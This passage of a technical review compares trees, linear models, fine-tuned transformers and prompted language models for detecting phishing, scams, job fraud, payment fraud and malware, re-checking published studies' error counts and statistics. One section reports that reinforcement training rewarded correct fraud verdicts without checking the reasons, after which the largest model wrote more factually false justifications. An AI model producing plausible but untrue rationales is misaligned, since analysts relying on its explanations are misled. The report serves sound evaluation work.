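If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A large value therefore suggests a real difference. A small value does not prove a match, because a small test set can hide a large difference. For that, we need a range of plausible differences. With n cases, the 95% interval is approximately:

(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

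Suppose a tree-based model misses 40 of 1,000 frauds and a transformer misses 30 at the same false-positive rate. The conclusion depends on how many frauds both models miss.

| | Only trees miss | Only transformer misses | Both miss | χ² | 95% interval for the transformer's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few shared misses | 25 | 15 | 15 | 2.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 points |
| Many shared misses | 12 | 2 | 28 | 5.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 points |

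The top row shows no significant difference, but it doesn't establish a match within the two-point margin, because the transformer could be 2.2 points better. The bottom row shows a real difference that is small enough to count as a match.

Published comparisons rarely come close to this standard. None of the studies of trained models below sets a margin or equalises the false-positive rates, and only Adjei and Ayivor's includes McNemar's test. Several give enough error counts for a reader to run some of the checks.

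### The business-email study

Adjei and Ayivor took 4,003 legitimate emails from the Enron archive and used GPT-4 to write fraudulent ones based on 30 types of scheme. They kept 3,987 of the fraudulent emails, for a total of 7,990. They trained both models on 6,404 emails and tested them on the other 1,586. They chose CatBoost's settings with an automated search.

The paper's figures differ between versions, and the CatBoost figures in this table are slightly better than those quoted earlier. The bottom two rows can be calculated from the recall and precision.

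| | CatBoost, 35 features | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 95.2% | 100% |
| Precision | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Frauds missed, of 785 | 38 | 0 |
| False alerts, of 801 legitimate emails | about 43 | about 3 |

CatBoost had a false-positive rate of 5.4%, compared with 0.4% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT also had higher recall, and equalising the false-positive rates could only widen that lead. In 100,000 legitimate emails, the same rates would produce about 5,400 false alerts from CatBoost and 370 from DistilBERT. CatBoost runs about eight times faster, but the gap in false alerts makes it hard to call the two models near-equivalent.

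It is unclear how well this comparison measures fraud detection, because either model could have simply distinguished Enron's prose of 2001 and 2002 from GPT-4's. Adjei and Ayivor made this problem worse when they prepared the data. They put disguised characters only into the fraudulent messages, and removing personal information from the Enron emails may have left traces only in the legitimate ones.

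The models may also use subject matter as a shortcut. CatBoost's most important feature was how many sums of money an email mentioned. The paper does not describe restricting the Enron sample to emails about payments, so a model could do well by separating emails about money from emails about meetings. It could then flag every real invoice, even though genuine payment requests are the legitimate emails that matter most for this task.

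Adjei and Ayivor knew about the age problem and collected 1,000 legitimate business emails from 2025 to test for it, but their paper gives no results for those emails. Even a count of false alarms on them would have been more informative than a more precise score on the Enron test.

This version still contradicts the counts at the 0.12 threshold. One missed fraud and 37 false alerts are both lower than 38 missed frauds and 43 false alerts, and a change of threshold cannot explain a drop in both.

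Adjei and Ayivor give a third account of how the models compare when they report McNemar's test. They give χ² = 18.38 and say that the models disagree on 1.6% of emails, or about 25. A split of 23 to 1 would produce that χ². But if CatBoost made 81 errors and DistilBERT made three, the models must disagree on at least 78 emails, and χ² would be above 70. Adjei and Ayivor also write in their conclusion that both models exceed 99.96% accuracy, which would mean that neither made an error on the 1,586 emails.

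DistilBERT is ahead in all of these figures, so its lead on this dataset is probably real, but the size of the lead is unknown. The result does not show that the task needs a transformer, because a linear model on TF-IDF, with neither attention nor pretraining, came within about 0.1 points of DistilBERT's F1. CatBoost was given 35 features instead of the words themselves, and those features discarded information that a simple model could use and that boosting could not recover.

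### Word counts against transformers

Trees and linear models do better when they receive the full vocabulary. *Multilingual Financial Fraud Detection Using Machine Learning and Transformer Models* (Uddin, Amin and colleagues, 2026) used 523 financial messages, about 80% of them in English and most of the rest in Bangla. The best model was a linear support vector machine (SVM) that received TF-IDF values for single words and word pairs. Like logistic regression, it gives each of these a weight, but it chooses the weights to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. The messages were split into five parts, and each part was used to test a model trained on the other four.

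| Model | Scams missed, of 310 | False alarms, of 213 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | 22 | 22 | 91.6% |
| Ensemble of classical models | 23 | 24 | 91.2% |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 22 | 91.0% |
| Transformer | 18 | 37 | 89.5% |

The transformer, which the paper does not name, had the highest recall, at 94.2% compared with 92.9% for the SVM. It found four more scams than the SVM but raised 15 more false alarms. Uddin and colleagues suggest that this trade-off could suit an organisation for which a missed fraud is very costly. But if the SVM's threshold were lowered until it raised as many false alarms as the transformer (37), it might find as many scams or more. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was slightly higher for the SVM (97.2% compared with 95.8%), though results varied by about as much from one fifth of the data to another.

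Overall, the SVM made 44 errors and the transformer made 55. We can't calculate McNemar's χ² without knowing how many errors the models shared, but the difference would be significant only if the transformer also made at least 37 of the SVM's 44 errors. The safest conclusion is that 523 messages were too few to show which model is more accurate. Perhaps 80 of the messages were in Bangla, which is certainly too few to draw conclusions about that language, and there are no separate results for them.

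Uddin and colleagues report that 97% of the study's scam messages contain a phone number and virtually none of the legitimate ones do. If that is right, a rule that flags every message with a phone number would miss about nine scams, raise almost no false alarms, and easily outperform all four models. TF-IDF could miss this pattern because it gives each phone number its own column, and a number that appears only once in the training messages doesn't help classify a message with a different number. A single feature, "contains a phone number", would fix that. However, the rule would wrongly flag legitimate messages from a bank that includes its helpline number in them.

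DistilBERT had a clearer lead in a larger benchmark. Dam, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DistilBERT for Efficient and Accurate Email Phishing Detection*, used a public collection of 17,538 emails and tested on 3,508 of them. DistilBERT reached 98.6% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for XGBoost on TF-IDF. DistilBERT again made fewer errors of both kinds, missing 25 of 1,312 phishing emails and raising 23 false alarms, while XGBoost missed 53 and raised 56. The paper's text swaps the two kinds of error, as its class totals show. The difference is too large to be luck in the choice of test emails, because χ² would be about 23 even if the models had no errors in common.

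The comparison favored DistilBERT, however. Dam and colleagues ran XGBoost at its default settings, and it finished behind a random forest and naive Bayes, a very simple method that treats each word as separate evidence. Those two reached 97.2%. They ran DistilBERT with settings chosen for the task and kept whichever training round scored best on the test emails, which makes the test part of the training. With only two or three rounds to choose from, this probably helped DistilBERT classify a few more emails correctly, rather than 60. A tuned XGBoost might close part of the gap.

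Cleaning the text may have hurt both models' performance. It removed links, punctuation and stop words, the common words that many text programs discard. Standard stop-word lists often include "not" and "before", which can distinguish a warning from a request. DistilBERT therefore outperformed the other model without much of the grammar that is supposed to give it an advantage.

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) notes that transformers have generally beaten word-count models on unaltered benchmarks. One exception is *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models (LLMs) Versus Machine Learning (ML)* (Tarapiah, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), which combined 26,365 emails from several public collections and emails written by language models. A random forest using 20,000 words and word pairs reached 99.5% accuracy, an SVM 99.4% and DistilBERT 98.4%. On the test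 set of about 5,270 emails, the forest made roughly 28 errors and DistilBERT 82. Gradient boosting, which also uses trees, was among the weakest models.

The random forest's lead is less secure than it looks. Tarapiah and colleagues report exactly the same accuracies for it on emails and on web addresses, 99.47% before balancing the classes and 99.59% after, which suggests a copying error. When they counted errors over all 26,365 emails, including those used for training, the classical models averaged 550 errors and the transformers 263. Those averages include weak models of both kinds, so they do not refute the forest's lead, but they favour the transformers. The share of phishing also varies by source, from 17% to 59%, so recognising where an email came from gives a model some help in predicting the label. Word counts are good at picking up the names and habits of one company or mailing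 list.

### Deceptive job advertisements

Fake job offers are a harder test in one respect, because a deceptive advertisement has to look real enough for people to apply. In *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) obtained 164 advertisements that anti-slavery charities had traced to cases of forced labour, and added 300 from employers the charities had vetted. Labels this reliable are rare in fraud research, where people often label messages without knowing what happened to those who answered them.

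Siraj and colleagues extracted the text from the advertisements and calculated 60 named features, such as readability, grammar errors and mentions of visas. Separately, they ran the text through a multilingual version of BERT and kept its embedding of 768 numbers. They trained three kinds of classifier on each set of inputs and reported the best. The test set had 93 advertisements, 33 of them deceptive.

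| Inputs | Best classifier | AUC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 keyword features | Logistic regression | 0.867 | 0.776–0.940 |
| BERT embedding | Random forest | 0.958 | 0.916–0.987 |
| 60 named text features | Logistic regression | 0.967 | 0.931–0.992 |
| Named text and image features | XGBoost | 0.992 | 0.978–1.000 |
| All features and the embedding | XGBoost | 0.994 | 0.983–1.000 |

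The named text features alone scored 0.009 higher than the embedding, a difference of about 18 of the 1,980 possible pairs of a deceptive and a legitimate advertisement in the test set. When Siraj and colleagues repeated the whole process five times, the embedding's score moved by up to 0.016, more than the gap between the two. The data therefore support only the claim that neither was clearly better, which is weaker than their conclusion that named features capture the meaning of the text "at least as well" as embeddings. The intervals are wide enough to hide a difference of several points in either direction, so the results don't establish that the two perform equally well.

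BERT was also limited because Siraj and colleagues used its embeddings without fine-tuning the network on job advertisements. That was reasonable with 371 training cases, but the result is little evidence of how a fine-tuned transformer would perform. It is stronger evidence about keywords, because a list of warning words did much worse than measures of how the whole text was written. The most useful single feature was a readability index based on the length of words and sentences.

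Contrary to some common advice about scams, spelling errors were about equally frequent in deceptive and legitimate advertisements, and urgent language was more common in the legitimate ones (38% compared with 27%). A hand-written rule that treated urgency as a sign of deception would therefore have been misleading. Mentions of visas or sponsorship distinguished the two classes far better, appearing in 49% of deceptive advertisements and 4% of legitimate ones. Siraj and colleagues explain that legitimate employers advertising domestic jobs rarely need to mention visas. In that case, the feature may partly separate jobs abroad from jobs at home, and an honest employer who sponsors visas could have its advertisements wrongly flagged.

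In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used far more data but weaker labels. They collected 85,841 job advertisements from small job boards in English, Chinese and Russian. They labelled an advertisement risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort website, and removed the numbers before training. In a manual check, 239 of 250 risky advertisements had at least one known warning sign of trafficking, compared with 9 of 170 safe ones. The label is still a guess about risk, unlike the confirmed cases from the charities.

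XGBoost beat DistilBERT in Zhou and colleagues' study, but both classifiers were trained on embeddings of the advertisements produced by another large transformer, either Qwen3-8B or BGE-M3. On the larger sample of 17,149 advertisements, with Qwen3 embeddings, XGBoost reached an accuracy of 0.92 and DistilBERT 0.89. (The paper's text gives XGBoost's accuracy as 0.95, but the results table lists 0.95 as its F1.) On a balanced sample of 5,632, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.91 with either embedding, while DistilBERT's was 0.88 with one and 0.89 with the other.

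Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT in an unusual way, feeding it embeddings from a different model. DistilBERT normally turns words into its own embeddings, and everything it learned in pretraining depends on them, so the change probably made much of that learning useless. They do not explain how the two models fit together. DistilBERT might have done better with the text of the advertisements as input. XGBoost's input came from a network with about 120 times as many parameters as DistilBERT. The study is therefore decent evidence that boosted trees make a good last step after a large transformer, but no evidence that they can replace one.

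The job boards supplied only 1,605 risky advertisements, so Zhou and colleagues added about 1,200 from pages they found by searching for the suspect phone numbers. If those pages differ from the job boards in layout or standard wording, a classifier could also use these differences as a shortcut, recognising the added advertisements without learning anything about recruitment.

### Prompted language models

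A prompted language model is attractive to an organisation with no labelled messages, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails. GPT-4o reached 95% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. All three scored below the word-count models that Dam and colleagues tested, which reached about 97% on different emails that may have come from the same public collection.

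Hasan and colleagues then made phishing rarer, with 20 phishing emails among 200. Precision fell to between 34% and 84%, depending on the model and the prompt. The lowest figure came from Grok-3 with a prompt that listed five warning signs. When the prompt only asked for a label, Grok-3's precision rose to 71%, but its recall fell from 97.5% to 65%. Listing warning signs apparently made the model label more emails as phishing, whether or not they were. Changing a prompt can thus act like moving a threshold, but nobody knows the direction or size of the change in advance.

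*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity to the prompt on 2,742 messages from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers. The models labelled each message "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". With a short prompt, Llama 3 8B correctly labelled 98.5% of the scams but only 2% of the clean messages. After the researchers added a list of common signs of a scam, it correctly labelled 82% of the scams and 65% of the clean messages. The list made the model less likely to label messages as scams, the opposite of what happened with Grok-3.

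The best of the nine models, all from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generations, chose the right label about 65% of the time. A BERT model fine-tuned on 1,200 messages was right 59% of the time, but the figures are not quite comparable because its test set had only 300 messages, with equal numbers of each label. A security company then tested Llama 3.1 70B and BERT on 59,991 of its own messages. Llama was right 60% of the time and BERT 39%. Topcuoglu and colleagues take this as evidence that large language models handle unfamiliar scams better. The results seem to support that, but about 52% of the company's messages were scams, so answering "scam" every time would have beaten BERT and come within about eight points of Llama.

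False alarms are still a problem with newer models. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, November 2026) tested four models on 1,500 emails. Jev 1.13, which returns a label and a confidence value instead of text, was the most accurate at 79.7%, followed by Nemotron 3 Ultra (78.9%), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (76.2%) and Llama 4 Maverick (72.8%). Jev found 725 of the 740 phishing emails but also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 38%.

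None of the models received the body of an email, so these scores are weaker evidence about language models than they seem. The models received the sender's address, the subject line, the length, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors, and whether there was a link or an attachment. All but the address and subject line are named features of the kind boosted trees use. Malik and colleagues did not train any trees on these inputs, so we don't know whether the information was insufficient or the models used it badly.

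In other tests in 2026, the models read the messages directly. *Beyond Detection* (2026) put models in live conversations, where they had to step in if the other party was a scammer. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) compared commercial models with two smaller language models fine-tuned on scam messages.

| Test | Model | Scams caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
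| *Beyond Detection* | GPT-4.1-mini | 120 of 240 | 1 of 60 |
| *Beyond Detection* | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 of 240 | 19 of 60 |
| *Beyond Detection* | Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 240 | 0 of 60 |
| *Counter-Scam System* | Gemini (version not given) | – | 351 of 1,426 |
| *Counter-Scam System* | Another commercial model | – | 38 of 1,426 |
| *Counter-Scam System* | Two fine-tuned models | – | 4 of 1,426 each |

Llama 3.1 8B intervened more often in honest conversations (32%) than in scams (24%), while Qwen2.5 7B never intervened. Someone who tested only one of these models could conclude that prompted models raise too many false alarms, miss scams or are quite careful, depending on the model. The fine-tuned models raised far fewer false alarms than the commercial ones, which suggests that labelled scam messages are still worth collecting.

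A model can also hold useful information that its verdict does not reflect. In *CT0*, the language model labelled every email safe when it had to give a single score, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Letting it write out an answer raised that to 60%. A logistic regression on six separate scores from the same model reached 92.5%. The model had evidently detected signs of phishing, but the regression needed some labelled emails to learn how to weigh them.

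This suggests using language models to fill in features for another classifier. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) tested how well models could identify a phishing email's theme, the action it asks for and the organisation it impersonates. GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of at least 98% on all three, while two open models with eight billion parameters did substantially worse. All the emails were phishing, so the study did not test detection. But an analyst can understand a feature such as "asks the reader to change bank details" and check it against the email, and no list of keywords could fill it in that reliably.

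None of these tests includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the scores are not an upper limit on performance. It is not yet known whether a stronger model would produce few enough false alarms for an ordinary inbox.

### Where each family led

Fine-tuned transformers beat boosted trees when both had only the text and there were thousands of labelled messages. DistilBERT was more accurate by roughly five points in a study with about 6,400 training emails, and by roughly two points in another with 14,000. BERT led boosted trees by three points in Grari and colleagues' spam test. But CatBoost was carefully tuned with only 35 features, while XGBoost used 10,000 words as features without tuning. Boosted trees with both careful tuning and thousands of word features might come closer.

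Linear models on word counts were often the stronger competitors to transformers. They performed nearly as well as DistilBERT on the business emails and at least as well as a transformer on 523 financial messages. There is little evidence that a transformer is worth the effort for an organisation with a few hundred labelled messages.

Named features worked best when people knew what to measure and had few cases to learn from, as with the job advertisements, or when the evidence was outside the wording. The check of domains and hosting had by far the lowest false-positive rate of any phishing detector here, 0.2%, without interpreting any sentences. Boosted trees also outperformed the other models when they used embeddings from a much larger transformer, but people can't read embeddings as they can named features.

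Trained models with enough examples from the same source as the test messages did better than prompted ones. Prompted models beat only a BERT model trained on 1,200 messages, and their lead was widest on messages from a company whose data BERT had never trained on.

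## Comparing them on transactions and program files

A bank usually decides whether to approve a card payment from a row in a table rather than from a message. The row lists the amount, time, card type, device, merchant and perhaps the number of earlier orders from the same email address. Antivirus software can describe a program file in the same way, by its size, its header and the system functions it uses. Some rows include text, such as a product name, but usually only a few words.

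### Why trees suit tables

Trees work well with columns on different scales. A split such as "amount above $500" depends only on the order of the values, so it can separate the same payments whether the table gives dollars, cents or logarithms. A neural network multiplies each value by a weight, so developers usually have to rescale the columns first, and one enormous payment can distort training.

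Trees also handle sudden changes easily. If a shop checks the identity of anyone who spends $500 or more, fraud may cluster at $499, and a tree can isolate those orders with two splits. A network can represent such a jump but tends to learn smoother curves. Irrelevant columns also harm trees less, because a tree ignores a column that never gives the best split, while a network starts with a weight on every column and has to learn which ones to shrink.

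*Interpretable versus Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites two general studies in which boosted trees matched or beat deep networks on tables (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2022; Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, 2022). Newer networks have narrowed the gap. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) compared XGBoost with TabM, a neural network designed for tables, on four public fraud datasets. They tuned both models and tested them on 8,000 transactions from each dataset.

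| Dataset | XGBoost precision | XGBoost recall | TabM precision | TabM recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCF | 92% | 86% | 92% | 79% |
| CCFRAUD | 32% | 92% | 71% | 62% |
| IEEE-CIS | 67% | 82% | 88% | 76% |
| PAYSIM | 55% | 92% | 100% | 85% |

TabM had a higher F1 than XGBoost on every dataset except CCF. On those three datasets, it had higher precision and lower recall, which raising XGBoost's threshold would also tend to produce. We therefore can't tell from these figures which model would find more fraud at the same false-positive rate. On CCF, the models had equal precision and XGBoost had higher recall, but the recall figures are consistent with a test set of only 14 frauds, so XGBoost found about one more than TabM. PAYSIM's test set was similarly small, with 13 frauds.

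The main weakness of tree models is that people have to prepare their input features. According to *FraudTransformer* (2025), XGBoost and LightGBM are strong, fast baselines for card fraud because they use behavioural features that people have designed. One such feature might be the number of payments made with a card in the past hour. If nobody calculates that number, a tree model that receives only the current payment cannot recover it.

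### Encoding cards, devices and email domains

Some columns contain names or identifiers instead of quantities, and a tree can't compare a value like "outlook.com" with a numerical threshold. Han, Liu and colleagues tested seven ways of handling such columns on the IEEE-CIS data, 590,540 transactions that a payment company released for a competition in 2019. About 3.5% are fraudulent. They studied eight columns that they call high-cardinality, meaning that the columns have many distinct values. One card identifier has 13,553 values and the device column has 1,786, although two of the eight have only four.

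Five of the encodings were fed to LightGBM with identical settings. The other two tests used CatBoost, which has its own encoding, and TabNet, another neural network for tables.

| What replaces a value such as "outlook.com" | Model | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A yes/no column for each common value | LightGBM | 0.952 | 0.761 |
| How common the value is | LightGBM | 0.952 | 0.763 |
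| One of five tiers, ordered by fraud rate | LightGBM | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| The value's fraud rate | LightGBM | 0.957 | 0.780 |
| An embedding from a small neural network | LightGBM | 0.961 | 0.793 |
| CatBoost's own version of the fraud rate | CatBoost | 0.960 | 0.822 |
| The value's fraud rate | TabNet | 0.952 | 0.783 |

The fraud rates need an adjustment, because a device that appears twice and is fraudulent both times would otherwise get a rate of 100%. The study adds 30 imaginary transactions with the average fraud rate to every value:

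adjusted rate = (frauds + 30 × 0.035) ÷ (transactions + 30)

For that device, the result is 3.05 ÷ 32, or 9.5%. The encoder also has to calculate each training row's rate from other rows, because a rate that included the row's own label would partly reveal the label the model is learning to predict.

The study proposes the tiers for auditors, who can see that outlook.com is in the top tier with a fraud rate of 16.5% and Comcast's domain is in the bottom one with 1.2%, and can object if a grouping looks wrong. But the plain fraud rate is just as easy to understand and was slightly more accurate, by 0.0023 in AUC. (The paper's abstract reports the tiers as more accurate.) The tiers' advantages are that they leave fewer groups to review and take a third of the time to compute and train.

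Readable encodings also don't make the whole model readable. LightGBM combined about 1,600 columns in up to 500 trees, and 339 of the original columns have anonymous names such as V1. An auditor could check how the model represents an email domain without being able to follow how the model uses it.

The embeddings gained 0.0064 in AUC over the tiers, so the model correctly ranked about six more pairs of fraudulent and legitimate transactions in every thousand. When the researchers trained on one of the eight columns at a time, the embeddings did worse than the simpler encodings on all eight. Their advantage therefore came from combinations, such as which cards, addresses and devices tend to occur together. People can't identify these combinations by reading an embedding's 30 numbers.

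CatBoost tied with the embeddings on AUC but had a much larger area under the precision-recall curve, which matters more when fraud is rare. TabNet had a lower AUC than LightGBM given the same inputs but a slightly larger precision-recall area, and it took about 20 times as long to train. With only a tenth of the data, TabNet's AUC fell to 0.811, while LightGBM with embeddings still reached 0.916. TabNet ran with its published default settings, so a tuned version might do better.

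All of these scores are probably too high, because the researchers split the transactions at random. A model could be trained on transactions from March and tested on ones from February, and a card's fraud rate could include frauds that happened after the transaction being scored. *Deployment-Oriented Interpretable Fraud Detection via Hybrid Explainable Boosting Machines with Concept–Raw Fusion* (2026) reports a test that split the same dataset by time, using the first 70% of transactions for training and the last 15% for testing. CatBoost's precision-recall area was 0.489 in that test, compared with 0.822 above. The two studies also prepared the columns differently, so the time-based split may not explain the whole gap.

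The same paper provides a rare measurement of how much accuracy a readable model loses on transactions. An explainable boosting machine, which gives each feature its own curve, scored 0.407, a noticeable loss, unlike in Greco and colleagues' phishing test. It used 63 features with plain meanings, such as how often a device had appeared with other customers, and eight anonymous columns. It scored 0.189 with just the 63 plain features and 0.372 with just the anonymous columns. Most of its performance therefore came from columns whose curves a person can inspect but whose meaning the publisher never disclosed.

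### Language models on transaction records

Tan and colleagues also tried six open-weight language models, with 12 to 120 billion parameters, on their four datasets, but the results were close to useless. They described each transaction in words and asked the model for a risk score from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as fraud.

In a second version, a random forest first selected the ten most informative columns. A program then retrieved 20 similar past transactions and added them to the prompt, each with a sentence on whether it was fraudulent. The table shows F1 scores and includes only the best of the six language models for each dataset. Choosing the best model after the test somewhat overstates the language models' performance.

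| Dataset | Language model, no examples | Language model, 20 examples | XGBoost | TabM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCF | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CCFRAUD | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| PAYSIM | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The examples helped enormously, but it isn't clear how much the language models contributed. Tan and colleagues found that Gemma 3, the best model on three of the datasets, mostly predicted the majority label among the retrieved examples. On PAYSIM, the transactions retrieved for 11 of the 13 frauds were all fraudulent, and those retrieved for the other two were all legitimate. Every language model had a recall of 85%, or 11 out of 13. A majority vote on the retrieved labels, without a language model, would have found the same 11, but the published comparison doesn't include this natural baseline.

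One of their cases also shows how easily a model can write a plausible rationale for different answers. A fraudster had made a $12 payment with a Gmail address. Without retrieved examples, GPT-OSS-20B scored the payment 2 and described Gmail as a common, reputable provider. With them, it scored the payment 4 and listed the Gmail address among the signs of fraud. The second answer had better evidence, since many of the retrieved Gmail payments were fraudulent, but either would sound reasonable to an analyst who saw only that one.

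Language models should do better when the record contains more text. In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used online orders from a Chinese payment company. The data included names, addresses, product descriptions and earlier orders linked to the same person. They trained three small Qwen3 models on 4,900 orders from 2023. Each model wrote several analyses of an order, and the training reinforced those that reached the right verdict. The test set had 5,000 orders from the first half of 2024, 480 of them fraudulent.

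Training roughly doubled F1, from 0.16–0.18 to 0.35–0.36. The best model caught 204 of the 480 frauds and wrongly flagged about 450 of the 4,520 legitimate orders, a false-positive rate of 10%. Four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.15–0.16 without this training, below the 0.175 that flagging every order would have scored.

Lin and colleagues argue that conventional models miss clues in the text, but they compared their models only with other language models. Many of the fields in their data would fit into a table, such as the number of days since an email address first appeared or the distance between the buyer's computer and the shipping address. Until someone trains tree-based models on these orders, we can't say whether an F1 of 0.36 is good for this data.

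The training also rewarded correct verdicts without checking whether the reasons were true. Another language model checked the written analyses for factual errors. The two smaller models passed more than 80% of the time both before and after training, but the largest model's pass rate fell by 47 percentage points. In one analysis, the largest model treated an email address being more than five years old as a sign that nobody had used it before.

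### Transformers trained on payment histories

Tree-based models are most likely to do worse than transformers when the order of events matters. Suppose a thief's first card is rejected, and within two minutes the thief tries a second card on the same device and a third on a new one. Each payment may look ordinary on its own. A tree-based model can detect the pattern if someone has added a column that counts the cards tried from one internet address in the past ten minutes. A transformer can instead take the sequence of payments as input, much as DistilBERT takes a sequence of words.

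Several payment companies have built such models. They first train them on unlabelled histories to predict a hidden part of a record or the next record, and then fine-tune them to detect fraud. *CADENCE* (2026) reports that the banking company Revolut trained its model, PRAGMA, on 24 billion events from the accounts of 26 million users, and that Visa trained its model on six billion card transactions. Visa's paper, *TREASURE* (2025), says its model also receives signals from the payment network, such as the code a bank sends when it declines a payment. These details don't show whether the models outperform tree-based models.

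Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), all from the payment company Ant International, tested trees and sequence models on the same public datasets in *ID2Pattern*. Their own model, also called ID2Pattern, replaces each card or device number with four facts about where it occurs in the history: its order of first appearance, whether it is new, how many times it has occurred and how many events ago it last occurred. A new customer's card can then resemble a familiar pattern even though its number has never occurred before. The trees received the history as summary statistics.

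This table gives recall at a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. BERT4Rec is an older transformer for sequences of events.

| Model | Bitcoin transactions | Money laundering (synthetic) | Card fraud (synthetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 4.1% | 43.9% | 2.9% |
| CatBoost | 4.6% | 39.7% | 4.4% |
| Plain transformer | 5.4% | 38.0% | 8.7% |
| BERT4Rec | 7.8% | 42.8% | 20.4% |
| ID2Pattern | 10.0% | 49.5% | 21.6% |

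The trees were far behind on card fraud. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because summary statistics discard the order in which people reuse or switch cards and merchants. On money laundering, XGBoost beat every model except ID2Pattern, so using a transformer is not enough by itself. Much of ID2Pattern's advantage comes from how it represents identities. Replacing that representation with a standard one reduced the model's area under the precision-recall curve on card fraud by 44%. An obvious next test is to give XGBoost those four facts about the current card and device as extra columns.

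The strongest evidence from a working payment system comes from the same company, Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test from June to October 2026 in which the company randomly assigned payments to a new transformer, an existing neural network or an XGBoost system that it refits periodically. Each system could intervene in 0.5% of payments. Losses as a share of payments were 37.9% lower with the transformer than with XGBoost, and 24.1% lower than with the existing network.

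In the first stage of the test, the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that the transformer scored highest included 29.8% of the fraudulent ones, compared with 16.5% for the older network and 7.4% for XGBoost. In the second stage, the models' decisions took effect, and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a dispute) were 28% lower with the transformer than with XGBoost, or 26% lower after adjusting for differences in dates.

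Random assignment makes luck or differences between customers an unlikely explanation for this result. However, the company was reporting on its own product, and it compared whole systems rather than two models with the same inputs. The transformer uses the histories of the user, card and device and a map of connections between users, as well as ordinary columns. Some of the improvement may come from that extra information, which engineers could also summarise for tree-based models.

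The company's tests with some inputs removed don't settle the matter. In a sample of past payments, the 0.5% that the full model ranked as most suspicious contained 10.1% of the fraud. At the same cutoff, a version with only the histories found 4.3%, and a version with only the ordinary columns found 0.3%, less than the 0.5% expected from picking payments at random. So the columns-only version is a poor stand-in for a good tree model, and its low score is weak evidence about how much fraud can be detected from a table.

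The card-fraud column in the table above may also be unreliable. Both Ant International papers test PRAGMA on synthetic card data from IBM, but it finds 3.4% of the frauds in Zhao and colleagues' paper and 72.1% in the other, with a similar number of alerts. The researchers must have prepared the data or the model very differently, and such choices could also have affected XGBoost's 2.9%.

An organisation also needs the infrastructure to run such a model. Ant International's model has about seven billion parameters, of which 1.7 billion are active for each task. Fetching the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and calculating the score on a graphics processor takes another 47 on average. That is within the company's limit of 250 milliseconds per payment, but a smaller firm may have neither the hardware nor the billions of past payments needed to train the model.

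### Program files

A program file is also a sequence, but a very long one. If every byte of a one-megabyte program were a token, a single attention calculation would need about a trillion comparisons. The alternative is to extract named properties from the file, using what people know about its format.

In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) recorded properties of 1.1 million Windows program files, such as the size of each section, the functions the program imports from Windows and the number of web addresses in it, and converted these properties into 2,351 columns. They trained LightGBM on these columns with default settings and compared it with MalConv, a neural network (though not a transformer) that takes the raw bytes as input. The test set had 100,000 malicious and 100,000 legitimate files, all newer than the training files.

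| | LightGBM | MalConv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Training time | 3 hours | 10 days |

At the 1% rate, LightGBM missed about 1,800 malicious files and MalConv missed about 2,700. Converting the files into columns for LightGBM took another 20 hours on a laptop, so the difference in time is a little smaller than it looks. Anderson and Roth didn't tune LightGBM, and they had to train MalConv on smaller batches than its designers used. They also included only malware that more than 40 antivirus products had recognised, which they acknowledge makes the dataset relatively easy.

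The columns are harder to read than the file properties they represent. There are too many function names to give each its own column, so a formula distributes them over 1,024 columns, and unrelated functions can share one. An analyst can read the list of functions that a file imports, but may not be able to tell which function produced a high value in one of these columns.

A model with named features can also learn shortcuts. Anderson and Roth also tested a free malware detector from Adobe, a decision tree that uses only seven properties of a file. It flagged 53% of the legitimate files. Earlier researchers suspected that it had learned to separate Windows' own files from all others, because most of its legitimate training files came from Windows. The detector's age may also have contributed to these errors.

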